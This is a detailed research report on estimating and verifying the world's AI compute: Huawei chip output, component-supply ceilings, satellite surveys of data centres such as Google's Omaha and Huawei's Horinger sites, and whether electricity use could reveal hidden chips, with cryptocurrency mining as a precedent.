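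The 750,000 chips are Ascend 950PRs, a version of the 950 that probably uses slower, cheaper memory that CXMT already makes in volume. Patel and colleagues had considered such memory unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference that needs the least memory bandwidth, and kept its scarce HBM for another version, the 950DT. The HBM limit behind the lower forecasts therefore doesn't apply to half of Huawei's expected output in 2026.

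Even the figure of 240,000 depends heavily on timing. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT's HBM production to rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These assumptions cut its estimate of chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100e. In Senate testimony in June 2026, Feith (2026) cited a much lower estimate from IFP, equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s. At about 2.5 H100e per B300, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e. The gap between the two estimates is about as large as Epoch AI's median estimate of all AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, but only 2 to 3% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

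Huawei's roadmap gives launch dates and specifications but no production volumes. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the Ascend 960, the successor to the 950. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that its two versions are due in the first and third quarters of 2027. Huawei also said it had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, systems that link many AI chips. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) identifies them as 910C systems. If each has 384 chips, as Huawei's standard 910C system does, Huawei had delivered at least 384,000 910Cs. That would put total output well above 200,000, but it is consistent with both McGuire's main case and Epoch AI's estimate.

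There is no similar figure yet for the 950. Huawei scheduled a cloud service based on it for 30 September in China and 30 November abroad, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Supply still seems tight. Taiwanese outlet SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) says one of Huawei's chairmen admitted the company could not meet demand even within China. Huawei also cut the number of chips in its planned 960 supernode from 15,488 to 4,096, which experts attributed to limits on production and HBM.

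### Component totals as a ceiling on the world count

The same reasoning can test the worldwide sales count. Every AI chip of a given design needs a known amount of memory and packaging, so dividing the world's supply of a component by the amount per chip gives the maximum number of chips that could exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database, launched in May 2026, that makes this comparison for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025. The database covers HBM, TSMC's advanced packaging (CoWoS) and TSMC's most advanced wafers.

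Epoch AI estimates the supply of each component from different records. For wafers it divides TSMC's revenue by a price per wafer, for packaging it uses analysts' estimates of capacity, and for HBM it relies mainly on memory makers' revenue. It calculates demand from its own chip sales data, with adjustments for unsold chips and for the weeks between making a component and selling the chip. For 2025 the comparison looks like this:

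| Component | World supply | Share used by the four designers | Supply ÷ use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $35 billion | 90% | 1.1 |
| CoWoS packaging | about 640,000 wafers | 87% | 1.15 |
| Advanced wafers | about 3.8 million | 10% | 10 |

If the estimates of supply and chip mix are right, the four designers could have made at most about 11% more chips than Epoch AI counted before running out of HBM. Advanced wafers don't give a useful upper limit, since most of them go into phones, computers and other products.

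The HBM left over in 2025 was worth about $3.5 billion. At $15 per gigabyte, it would have been enough for about 2.9 million chips with the H100's 80 gigabytes, or 800,000 with the B300's 288 gigabytes, which is 2 to 3 million H100e of computing power. The leftover packaging capacity would have been enough for a million or more chips of the kind Nvidia sold that year, though part of it probably stood idle. These are upper limits for all chips from outside the four companies, including Meta's and Microsoft's known chips.

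These limits are very sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Another Epoch AI analysis puts the four designers' share of packaging above 90% rather than at 87%, which would shrink the remainder from 13% of supply to less than 10%.

The chips in the sales count fit within the component supply. Epoch AI puts the probability that demand exceeded supply in 2025 at about 0% for packaging and 5% for HBM. But this is a weak test for whether the count includes chips that don't exist. Amazon's 1.1 million Trainium2 chips used about 6% of the year's HBM. If the database had still included the 1.1 million extra Trainium2s that Epoch AI removed from its sales count in March 2026, the four designers' share of HBM would have risen from 90% to about 96%. That would still have fit within the supply, so the test would not have revealed the overcount.

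Outside estimates provide some further support. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000. For Google in 2025, JP Morgan estimated 96,000 and Epoch AI 81,000, although JP Morgan's figure may include other companies' chips. The component method also counts unsold chips, which a sales count misses. Epoch AI includes about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025, and 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that export controls had left unsold earlier that year.

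The database also shows China's rush to buy HBM before the restrictions. About $2.65 billion of the world's HBM supply went to buyers or uses outside the four designers in the last quarter of 2024, compared with $940 million the next quarter. Samsung's 7 million stacks would have cost $1.3 to $1.7 billion, which accounts for most of the difference. The purchase stood out because it happened within weeks. Spread over two years, it would have added about $200 million a quarter, too little to distinguish from error.

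The database would have missed TSMC's dies for Huawei because it doesn't cover the older process used to make them. It also leaves out SMIC's wafers and doesn't list CXMT among the HBM makers. As CXMT's production grows, the amount of HBM outside the ceiling will grow too.

### Whether a chip factory could be secret

Huawei has tried to hide who owns its factories. Patel and colleagues describe a growing network of shell companies and large new cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, and believe that Huawei owns and runs several of the plants. Outsiders have still found the buildings and the spending. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

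A secret factory would need the same equipment as a known one. The hardest equipment to obtain is the lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto wafers. Blablová and Rahman note that the Dutch company ASML makes almost all the advanced ones, so its sales records cover nearly every machine. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC still depends on foreign suppliers for some chemicals and materials. A secret factory would have to keep buying these for as long as it ran.

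These obstacles are smaller for chips like Huawei's than for Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues note that ASML can still sell China an older machine, the NXT:1980, that is good enough for SMIC's process. They also think more than $30 billion of imported tools may have been diverted to Huawei's network, and Chinese companies have stockpiled equipment. A buyer could report that machines are for ordinary chips and then move them elsewhere. Memory is a further obstacle only if the chips use HBM. A secret factory making a million 910Cs a year would need about 10 million HBM stacks, five times what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in 2026, but a chip like the 950PR would need none.

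These accounts contain no evidence of an advanced chip factory that outsiders have missed entirely, and China's dependence on foreign machines makes a large one unlikely today. A hidden factory will be harder to rule out if China replaces its foreign suppliers. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70% self-sufficient in chips by 2028.

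Hiding chips from a known factory would be much easier. The Sophgo order went through TSMC, one of the most closely watched manufacturers in the world, and Huawei still received millions of dies before anyone stopped it. It takes about 200,000 Ascend 950s to match 100,000 H100e. With a die yield of 35% and a packaging yield of 80%, SMIC would need about 860 wafers a month for a year to make them, or 1.4% of the 60,000 a month that Patel and colleagues forecast for its advanced lines in 2026. Analysts who knew that 9,000 wafers a month went to Ascend chips would miss about 200,000 chips a year if they assumed a die yield of 35% and it was really 38.5%.

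## Satellite images: Epoch AI's survey of large data centres

Sales and factory records show roughly how many chips exist but not where they are. Epoch AI looks for them with a survey of large data centres, which now covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. Nobody has disclosed the number of chips at most of these sites, so Epoch AI often estimates the power of the equipment from the cooling machinery outside the buildings, and then the number of chips from the power. The method works because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a large data centre needs big, visible machines to remove it.

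### Finding the buildings

Epoch AI gets most of its candidate sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, which often give only a rough location. The New York Times, for example, reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, and Epoch AI read that some were in Madison County. On satellite images of the county, the team found a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings there because they looked like an Amazon data centre it had studied in Indiana. It found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio.

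Warehouses can look like data centres from above because both are large and flat-roofed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that a big building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. A data centre has cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and usually a substation nearby. These signs vary between countries. For example, substations are often indoors in China, and can be in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates.

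Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are too coarse to show fans, but they are frequent enough to date the clearing of land and the completion of a roof. Analysts need images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less to identify most of the equipment, and smaller than 30 centimetres to identify the small fans on some cooling units. Commercial providers charge from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre for such images, so buying them for a known site is much cheaper than searching a whole country.

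Permits fill some of the gaps. US data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists the number and size of the generators. Operators often install enough backup power for the whole site, so Epoch AI can use the permit to make a second estimate of the site's capacity. However, the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup than that. Permits and company announcements also describe plans, which may change. The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements with images for two sites, in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee, and found inconsistencies.

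### From fans to chips

To work out how much heat a cooling unit can remove, Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of products. It found that capacity depends strongly on features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. The rest of the calculation has two steps:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

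number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

IT power is the power used by the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The factor of 1.74 accounts for the power used by everything in the computer halls besides the AI chips, including ordinary processors, memory and networking. By this formula, 100 megawatts of IT power is enough for about 57,000 chips of 1,000 watts each.

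One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry counts 3 gallons a minute as one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts. At that rate, the towers' capacity is 212 megawatts, within 1% of the model's result.

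This check confirms only the cooling capacity. Dividing 210.5 megawatts by a plausible overhead of 1 to 1.2 would give 175 to 210 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building at only 79 megawatts and doesn't explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers, or the building may hold less equipment than the towers could cool. Cooling capacity is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the chips' power use, which may be far lower.

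The step from power to chips depends on knowing the chip model, which satellite images don't show. Epoch AI infers it from the owner and the opening date, using its estimates of which chips each company has bought and assuming that chips start work one quarter after their sale. At Omaha, this makes a large difference between buildings with the same power:

| Building at Omaha | Opening | IT power | H100e |
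|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

If building 3 contains only TPUv7s, at 2.3 H100e each, it holds about 48,000 chips. If Google had filled it with the same mix of chips as building 2, its capacity would be less than half Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI doesn't give a general margin of error for this step.

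Epoch AI does give errors for its power estimate. According to Epoch AI, manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be between half and twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. The errors have been smaller in practice: when Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate based on a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But this wasn't an independent test, because the errors were larger at first and the team used the same figures to adjust the model. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For building 3 at Omaha, that means 56 to 111 megawatts, or 34,000 to 68,000 chips, even if the chip model is right.

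Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the team mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts. The team noticed the mistake only because that figure was far too high for a building of that size, and an error of 50% would have been harder to spot.

Using several independent sources makes such mistakes less likely. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

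Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, cited by the Federation of American Scientists, argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are all difficult to determine from satellite images. The Federation accepts in its own report that no image can show the chips themselves, but defends using images for broad estimates of capacity. The Omaha case supports both positions, because the model measured the towers almost perfectly but most of the information about the chips came from other sources.

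### The chips that the survey has not located

When Koopmanschap and Barten used the survey, it covered 15% of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that by 3 December 2026 the survey covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because coverage is the capacity at the surveyed sites divided by the world's capacity, and both are uncertain. The share still to be located could be anywhere from 21% to 70%.

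Much of the missing capacity is at sites Epoch AI hasn't looked for. The team gives priority to the largest data centres and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that opened before 2024. It says that data centres below 100 megawatts could together have significant computing capacity. Even one such site can still hold many chips. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, has 1.11 million H100e and 946 megawatts of IT power. At the same ratio, a 100-megawatt site would have nearly 120,000 H100e.

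Coverage is also uneven between countries. Most of the sites are in the United States, including 14 in Texas. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to make the survey more balanced, but it often lacks the kinds of permits and local news reports that help it find sites in the United States.

Other chips are in buildings where the method works poorly. Amazon's standard data centre, which can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, has no obvious fans outside, so Epoch AI can't use its cooling model. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Some cooling equipment, such as large water-cooled chillers, is also hard to see because it is usually indoors.

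Rented data centre space is also hard to assess. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that Meta's Prometheus includes colocation facilities, which are buildings where companies rent space for their servers. An analyst can estimate a building's total cooling from an image, but can't tell how much serves each tenant or how much serves AI chips. Smaller data centres may also occupy existing city buildings that don't look like data centres.

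### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI applied the method to a Huawei-owned AI data centre near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that its working chips amount to 81,000 H100e, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

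The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the North zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another had no visible cooling equipment. The equipment in this zone had not changed for at least six months. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power as average servers in the same space, so Cottier and Bye concluded these buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. This left four finished buildings in the other two zones, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

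They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, some of the fans had coloured "ghosts", which moving fans leave because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. By August 2026 three of the four buildings showed such signs.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the results for each building:

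| Building | In use by | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | December 2026 (estimate) | 46 MW | 23,000 |

The total is 216 megawatts rather than 286 because Epoch AI assumed that only about 76% of the server space was occupied. The 76% figure comes from a report about the whole Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus, and Huawei's AI buildings may be fuller or emptier than average. If the three working buildings were full, they would have about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

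Cottier and Bye converted the power into chips using Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales and an assumed four months between sale and use. They got about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. They consider this plausible because the 910Cs are only 11% of the 907,000 that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. But an estimate twice as high would also fit within those sales, so the comparison could reveal only a very large error.

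The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so its upper end is almost four times its lower end. For Nvidia's B300 in Epoch AI's sales data, that ratio is 1.4. Even with this uncertainty, Horinger has far less capacity than Colossus 2, since the interval corresponds to between 3% and 13% of the American site's capacity. Most of the difference is because Horinger has only 18% of Colossus 2's IT power. The rest is because Huawei's chips are less efficient, providing about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2.

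The images showed how many buildings Huawei had finished, which of them had dense cooling and roughly when they started operating. Building 4, for example, still had a crane over it on 5 March 2026 and was operating by 12 May, so it could have started at any time in between.

Epoch AI relied on documents for the rest. It lists regulatory filings among its evidence for Omaha but not for Horinger, where it used scattered disclosures. Huawei's documentation indicated that the Horinger campus had servers designed for training and running large models. Epoch AI learnt from a local government announcement that building 2 had passed a completion filing around 23 September, and added three months for installing servers. Another report puts the capacity of a building still under construction at 100,000 AI chips. A further report mentions an eventual total of up to 50 buildings, which is unconfirmed.

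The chip model is also an inference from Huawei's ownership and sales. If the working buildings contained Nvidia chips with as much computing capacity per megawatt as those at Colossus 2, their total capacity would be about 200,000 H100e, well above the top of the confidence interval. An image of the roof would look the same in either case, though there is no particular reason to think the buildings contain Nvidia chips.

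In a broad search of the main data centre regions, Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that are probably as large as Horinger or slightly larger: Huawei's site in Wuhu and one in Ulanqab owned by the company VNET. They don't claim to have examined every site in China.

### How small a data centre can be and still be visible

Epoch AI usually learns about a site before it studies the images. Somebody looking for undeclared data centres would have to start with the images and search through huge numbers of ordinary buildings. Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that identifies data centres in satellite images, is an early test of whether a computer could do this search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below 10 megawatts, which were 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

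Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites the sample contained, and the strength of the result depends on that number. A classifier that misses one large site in ten would still have a 35% chance of finding all of them in a sample of ten, but only a 4% chance in a sample of 30. The evidence about small sites is also weak, because a classifier that finds half of them would miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier could start to fail at any size in that range.

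How useful a search is also depends on how often the classifier mistakes other buildings for data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten give no figure for this. They cite Pilz and Heim's estimate that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023. If a search covered a million buildings and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of them, investigators would have to check 10,000 false alarms, far more than the estimated number of data centres of that size. Any test of the classifier also uses data centres that somebody has already identified, which are probably easier to recognise than those nobody has found.

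There is better evidence for a limit of roughly this size in the cooling equipment itself. Koopmanschap and Barten compare data centres of three sizes, assuming about 1,000 watts per H100e:

| Capacity | Heat | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Groups of tall cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chiller plants | Mostly at very large buildings |
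| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Two to six small cooling units with outdoor condensers | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar equipment |

A data centre with 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. Among US commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres, 43% have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A group of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore unusual. One tower would not be enough to identify a data centre, because 3% of a million buildings is still 30,000.

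Cooling towers are worth their cost only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A data centre with 1,000 H100e uses air-cooled chillers instead, which would not stand out on a medium-sized commercial building. A data centre with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning from the outside. Photographs from aircraft would show more detail, but still only of the building's exterior, and a government can close its airspace. Electricity records are also less useful for small data centres, which are similarly hard to distinguish from other users.

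This limit is a quantity of heat, so the number of H100e that fit below it depends on how efficient the chips are. Ten megawatts supports about 4,800 H100e at Horinger's ratio of H100e per megawatt and nearly 12,000 at Colossus 2's. It would support about 51,000 at the ratio Epoch AI projects for the fifth building at Omaha in 2028. An inspector who could find every 10-megawatt site would therefore miss more and more computing capacity as chips became more efficient.

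All of these sizes are for data centres that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but they don't rule it out. An operator could build underground, for example, out of view of satellites. Ground sensors might pick up the vibration of the cooling machinery, but only if somebody already knew where to put them.

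## Electricity: AI data centres and the precedent of cryptocurrency mining

Chips that satellite images miss still need electricity. In principle, a country's electricity use could provide a check on its chip count, and an unexplained load could reveal a hidden site. Governments have already faced a similar problem with cryptocurrency miners, who run many specialised computers and sometimes have reasons to avoid attention.

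### From chips to electricity and back

The conversion starts with a chip's rated power, which is roughly the most it draws at full load. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.53 to include the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other computing equipment such as network switches, and by 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. For 100,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts each, this gives:

| What the figure includes | Factor | Peak power |
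|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | – | 100 MW |
| Complete servers | 1.53 | 153 MW |
| All computing equipment | 1.14 | 174 MW |
| Whole data centre | 1.4 | 244 MW |

The first two factors multiply to give the 1.74 in the satellite method and come from the specifications of one Nvidia system, the GB200. For the older H100 servers, Epoch AI uses 1.82. The factor of 1.4 applies when the data centre is running at its peak. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the latest estimate from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, puts the yearly average for US facilities with AI equipment at 1.145. With that figure, the total overhead falls from 2.44 to about 2.

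An electricity meter records energy used over time, so the next step is to estimate average power. Smith and colleagues use this formula for servers:

average power = busy power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

They assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. Servers that train models have a utilisation of 80%. Servers that run finished models for users (inference) reach only 20% by 2030, because operators need enough of them for the busiest hours. If a busy server draws its full rated power, servers average 84% of their rated power for training and 36% for inference. The 100,000 chips would use about 1.5 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) a year for training, or 0.6 TWh for inference.

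Estimating the number of chips from electricity use is just as uncertain. A data centre that uses 1 TWh a year could have 68,000 of these chips if it trains models, or 159,000 if it serves users.

### The official estimates

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes some of the most widely used figures on data centre electricity use. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the total at 485 TWh in 2025. AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh of that, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which draws on IEA data.

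The number of chips sold implies a lower figure. Epoch AI estimates that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full power, including a factor of 2.5 for overhead. The chips themselves account for 12 gigawatts, or about 600 watts per H100e. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, says that data centres' power requirements have roughly doubled every year. If the chips' rated power rose steadily from 6 to 12 gigawatts during 2025, it averaged about 8.7 gigawatts. With an overhead of 2, the year's consumption would be:

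| Assumption | Electricity in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Every chip at full power all year | about 150 TWh |
| All chips used for training | about 127 TWh |
| All chips used for inference | about 55 TWh |
| IEA estimate for AI-focused data centres | 155 TWh |

The IEA's figure is higher than all three results, even though the calculation includes chips not yet switched on. If uncounted chips explained the whole difference, the true number would be 22% higher than Epoch AI's count in the training case and almost three times as high in the inference case. The supply of high-bandwidth memory rules out anything close to three times as many. More likely, AI-focused data centres also contain ordinary servers, storage and older chips, or the IEA assumes the equipment is used more heavily. The growth rates also differ. The IEA estimates that these data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024,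 while the chips' power requirement roughly doubled.

Even a close match would have been weak evidence, because the official estimates also start from chip sales. Smith and colleagues multiply the number of servers and AI chips by their modelled power use. The shipment figures come from the research firm IDC, whose analysts use chip revenue, average prices and memory production, much as Epoch AI does. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes the IEA's 2025 estimate as extending the Berkeley method to the whole world.

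The shipment data are uncertain too. IDC has no separate US figure for custom AI chips such as Google's TPUs, so Smith and colleagues assign the world total to the United States. However, Google also rents out TPUs in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Smith and colleagues also found that recent forecasts of chip shipments in 2030 were up to 50% lower than earlier ones.

They estimate that US data centres of all kinds used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. An error of just 1% in that total would be enough to run about 130,000 of the 1,000-watt chips for training all year. The actual error is probably much larger, as their scenarios for 2030 suggest:

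| Change in assumptions | US data centres in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 649 TWh | – |
| 15% fewer AI chips shipped | 578 TWh | −11% |
| 15% more custom AI chips shipped | 664 TWh | +2% |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 TWh | −9% |
| Inference servers work harder and draw more when idle | 782 TWh | +21% |

The last scenario has the largest effect but adds no chips. It raises both the utilisation of inference servers and the idle power of AI servers from 20% to 30%. The additional 133 TWh would be enough to power training on about 9 million of the 1,000-watt chips.

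There is little evidence to settle either assumption. The laboratory's previous report had put inference utilisation at 40%, and the team halved that figure on the advice of industry experts, without measurements to confirm the change. Measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory support the 20% figure for idle power, but some experts suggested that idle power could reach 50% in commercial data centres, where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly.

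Estimates of current consumption also differ. Our World in Data compares the IEA's 485 TWh for 2025 with 788 TWh from S&P Global. S&P includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably uses 150 to 200 TWh. Subtracting this leaves a difference of 100 to 150 TWh, nearly as much as the IEA attributes to all AI-focused data centres. S&P starts from the capacity of data centres and has to assume how much of that capacity operators use.

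Meter readings would give an independent check, but they are rarely public. According to the IEA, open data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

### Looking for miners in the United States

Bitcoin miners earn new coins by making trillions of guesses per second at a mathematical puzzle. Their main running cost is electricity, and many moved to the United States after China cracked down on mining in 2021. Members of Congress and grid planners wanted to know how much power they were using. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), published by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, estimated their electricity use in two ways.

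The top-down estimate started with the hash rate of the whole Bitcoin network, the total number of guesses per second, which can be inferred from the network's public records. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance converts the hash rate into electricity use by assuming that miners use a mix of machines that would be profitable to run. For 2023 this gave a range of 67 to 240 TWh worldwide. EIA multiplied the range by the US share of mining, 37.8%, to get 25 to 91 TWh, or 0.6 to 2.3% of US electricity consumption. The share was two years old, because Cambridge had published no newer figure than the one for January 2022.

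For its bottom-up estimate, EIA found 137 mining sites. It could establish the maximum power of 101 of them, which totalled 10,275 megawatts. If those 101 sites ran at 80% of capacity, they used about 70 TWh a year.

The second estimate falls within the range of the first, but the range is so wide that the agreement is weak evidence for either. EIA's 70 TWh also leaves out the 36 sites of unknown capacity. If those sites were as large on average as the others, the total would be nearly 100 TWh, above the top of the range. They may well have been smaller, since less information was available about them, but EIA could also have missed other sites.

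Nobody can make a top-down estimate of AI's electricity use like those for cryptocurrency mining, because AI chips don't contribute to a public total like the hash rate. Even with the hash rate, the Cambridge estimate of mining's electricity use for 2023 was uncertain by a factor of more than three, because nobody knew how efficient the miners' machines were.

EIA found the 137 sites through trade publications, company accounts, news reports, internet searches and mining companies' replies to letters from Congress, not through unusual electricity use. Electricity records helped once it knew where to look. Press articles and company reports led it to five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania. EIA's data on power plants then showed that their output had risen sharply from 2021, and that they were using more of it on site.

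To get better figures, the EIA planned a compulsory monthly survey of miners from February to July 2024. It received emergency approval for the survey but later discontinued it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still lists better tracking of the size of mining operations as an option for the federal government.

### Mining in China after the ban

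Cambridge's data showed China's share of Bitcoin mining falling to zero after the 2021 ban, then returning to about a fifth of world activity within months. Cambridge bases these figures on data from mining pools, not on electricity data. Mining pools combine the work of many miners and divide the rewards. Participating pools report where their miners appear to be, based on the miners' internet addresses.

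A miner who connects through a server abroad therefore appears to be in another country, and miners in other pools don't appear at all. Some machines certainly left China, but the recorded fall to zero was probably not real. Disguising their addresses for a few months would have been far easier for the remaining miners than shipping their machines out of the country and back while the ban was still in force. EIA also mentions reports that some mining continued in China.

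A fifth of Cambridge's central estimate of 120 TWh for 2023 would be 24 TWh a year. That is enough to train models on about 1.6 million of the 1,000-watt chips, but it is well under 1% of China's electricity consumption. Outside researchers could lose track of a load that large because they had no access to Chinese meters. Chinese grid companies did have access, so the case is weak evidence of what a government can find within its own borders. It is more relevant to an international agreement, where the government that holds the meter readings might be hiding the chips.

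### Whether electricity can reveal a hidden site

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that power use would expose secret data centres. They worry mainly about a government spreading its chips over many small sites and linking them to train one model. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 US homes. Twenty of these sites would have 100,000 H100s and use 120 megawatts.

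In a large country, the twenty sites' combined demand of 120 megawatts would not be noticeable in national statistics. Average US demand is about 450,000 megawatts, so the sites would account for less than 0.03% of it. The low and high ends of EIA's estimate for cryptocurrency mining differ by 66 TWh a year, equivalent to a constant 7,500 megawatts, which is more than 60 times the sites' demand. The sites' share would be larger in a small country such as New Zealand, where 120 megawatts would be 1.7% of peak demand of about 7,000 megawatts.

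However, an investigator with access to utility records would look at individual customers. A utility knows which customers draw 6 megawatts but may not know what they use it for. Many other businesses also use large amounts of power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten compare these other loads with Pilz and Heim's counts of data centres from 2023:

| Site | Data centres at least this large, worldwide | Other customers with similar loads |
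|---|---|---|
| 10 MW (about 10,000 H100e) | 335 to 1,325 | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, mining sites, large hospitals |
| 1 MW (about 1,000 H100e) | No direct estimate | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses |
| 0.1 MW (about 100 H100e) | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of commercial customers in the United States alone |

Pilz and Heim were 70% confident in their range for the number of data centres above 10 megawatts. They thought it was probably too low even then, because their data lacked many Chinese sites and data centres that companies run for themselves. Most of today's AI data centres are also newer than these counts. Even so, inspectors could plausibly visit every data centre above 10 megawatts, but they could not visit every customer above 0.1 megawatts.

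The pattern of electricity use might help identify AI data centres. The IEA reports that their servers' power use repeatedly swings by more than 50% of rated capacity within a second, which would be unusual for a cold-storage warehouse. Hourly or monthly meter readings would not show these swings, though, and data centres increasingly use batteries to smooth them. The load from servers used for inference also rises and falls with users' daily routine, so it may look more like that of an ordinary business.

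A hidden site could also avoid the grid. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites the research firm Cleanview's finding that a third of planned data centres would have their own power supply, mostly from gas. As this becomes more common, a data centre without a grid connection will attract less suspicion. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States also has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to produce tens of megawatts of electricity or more.

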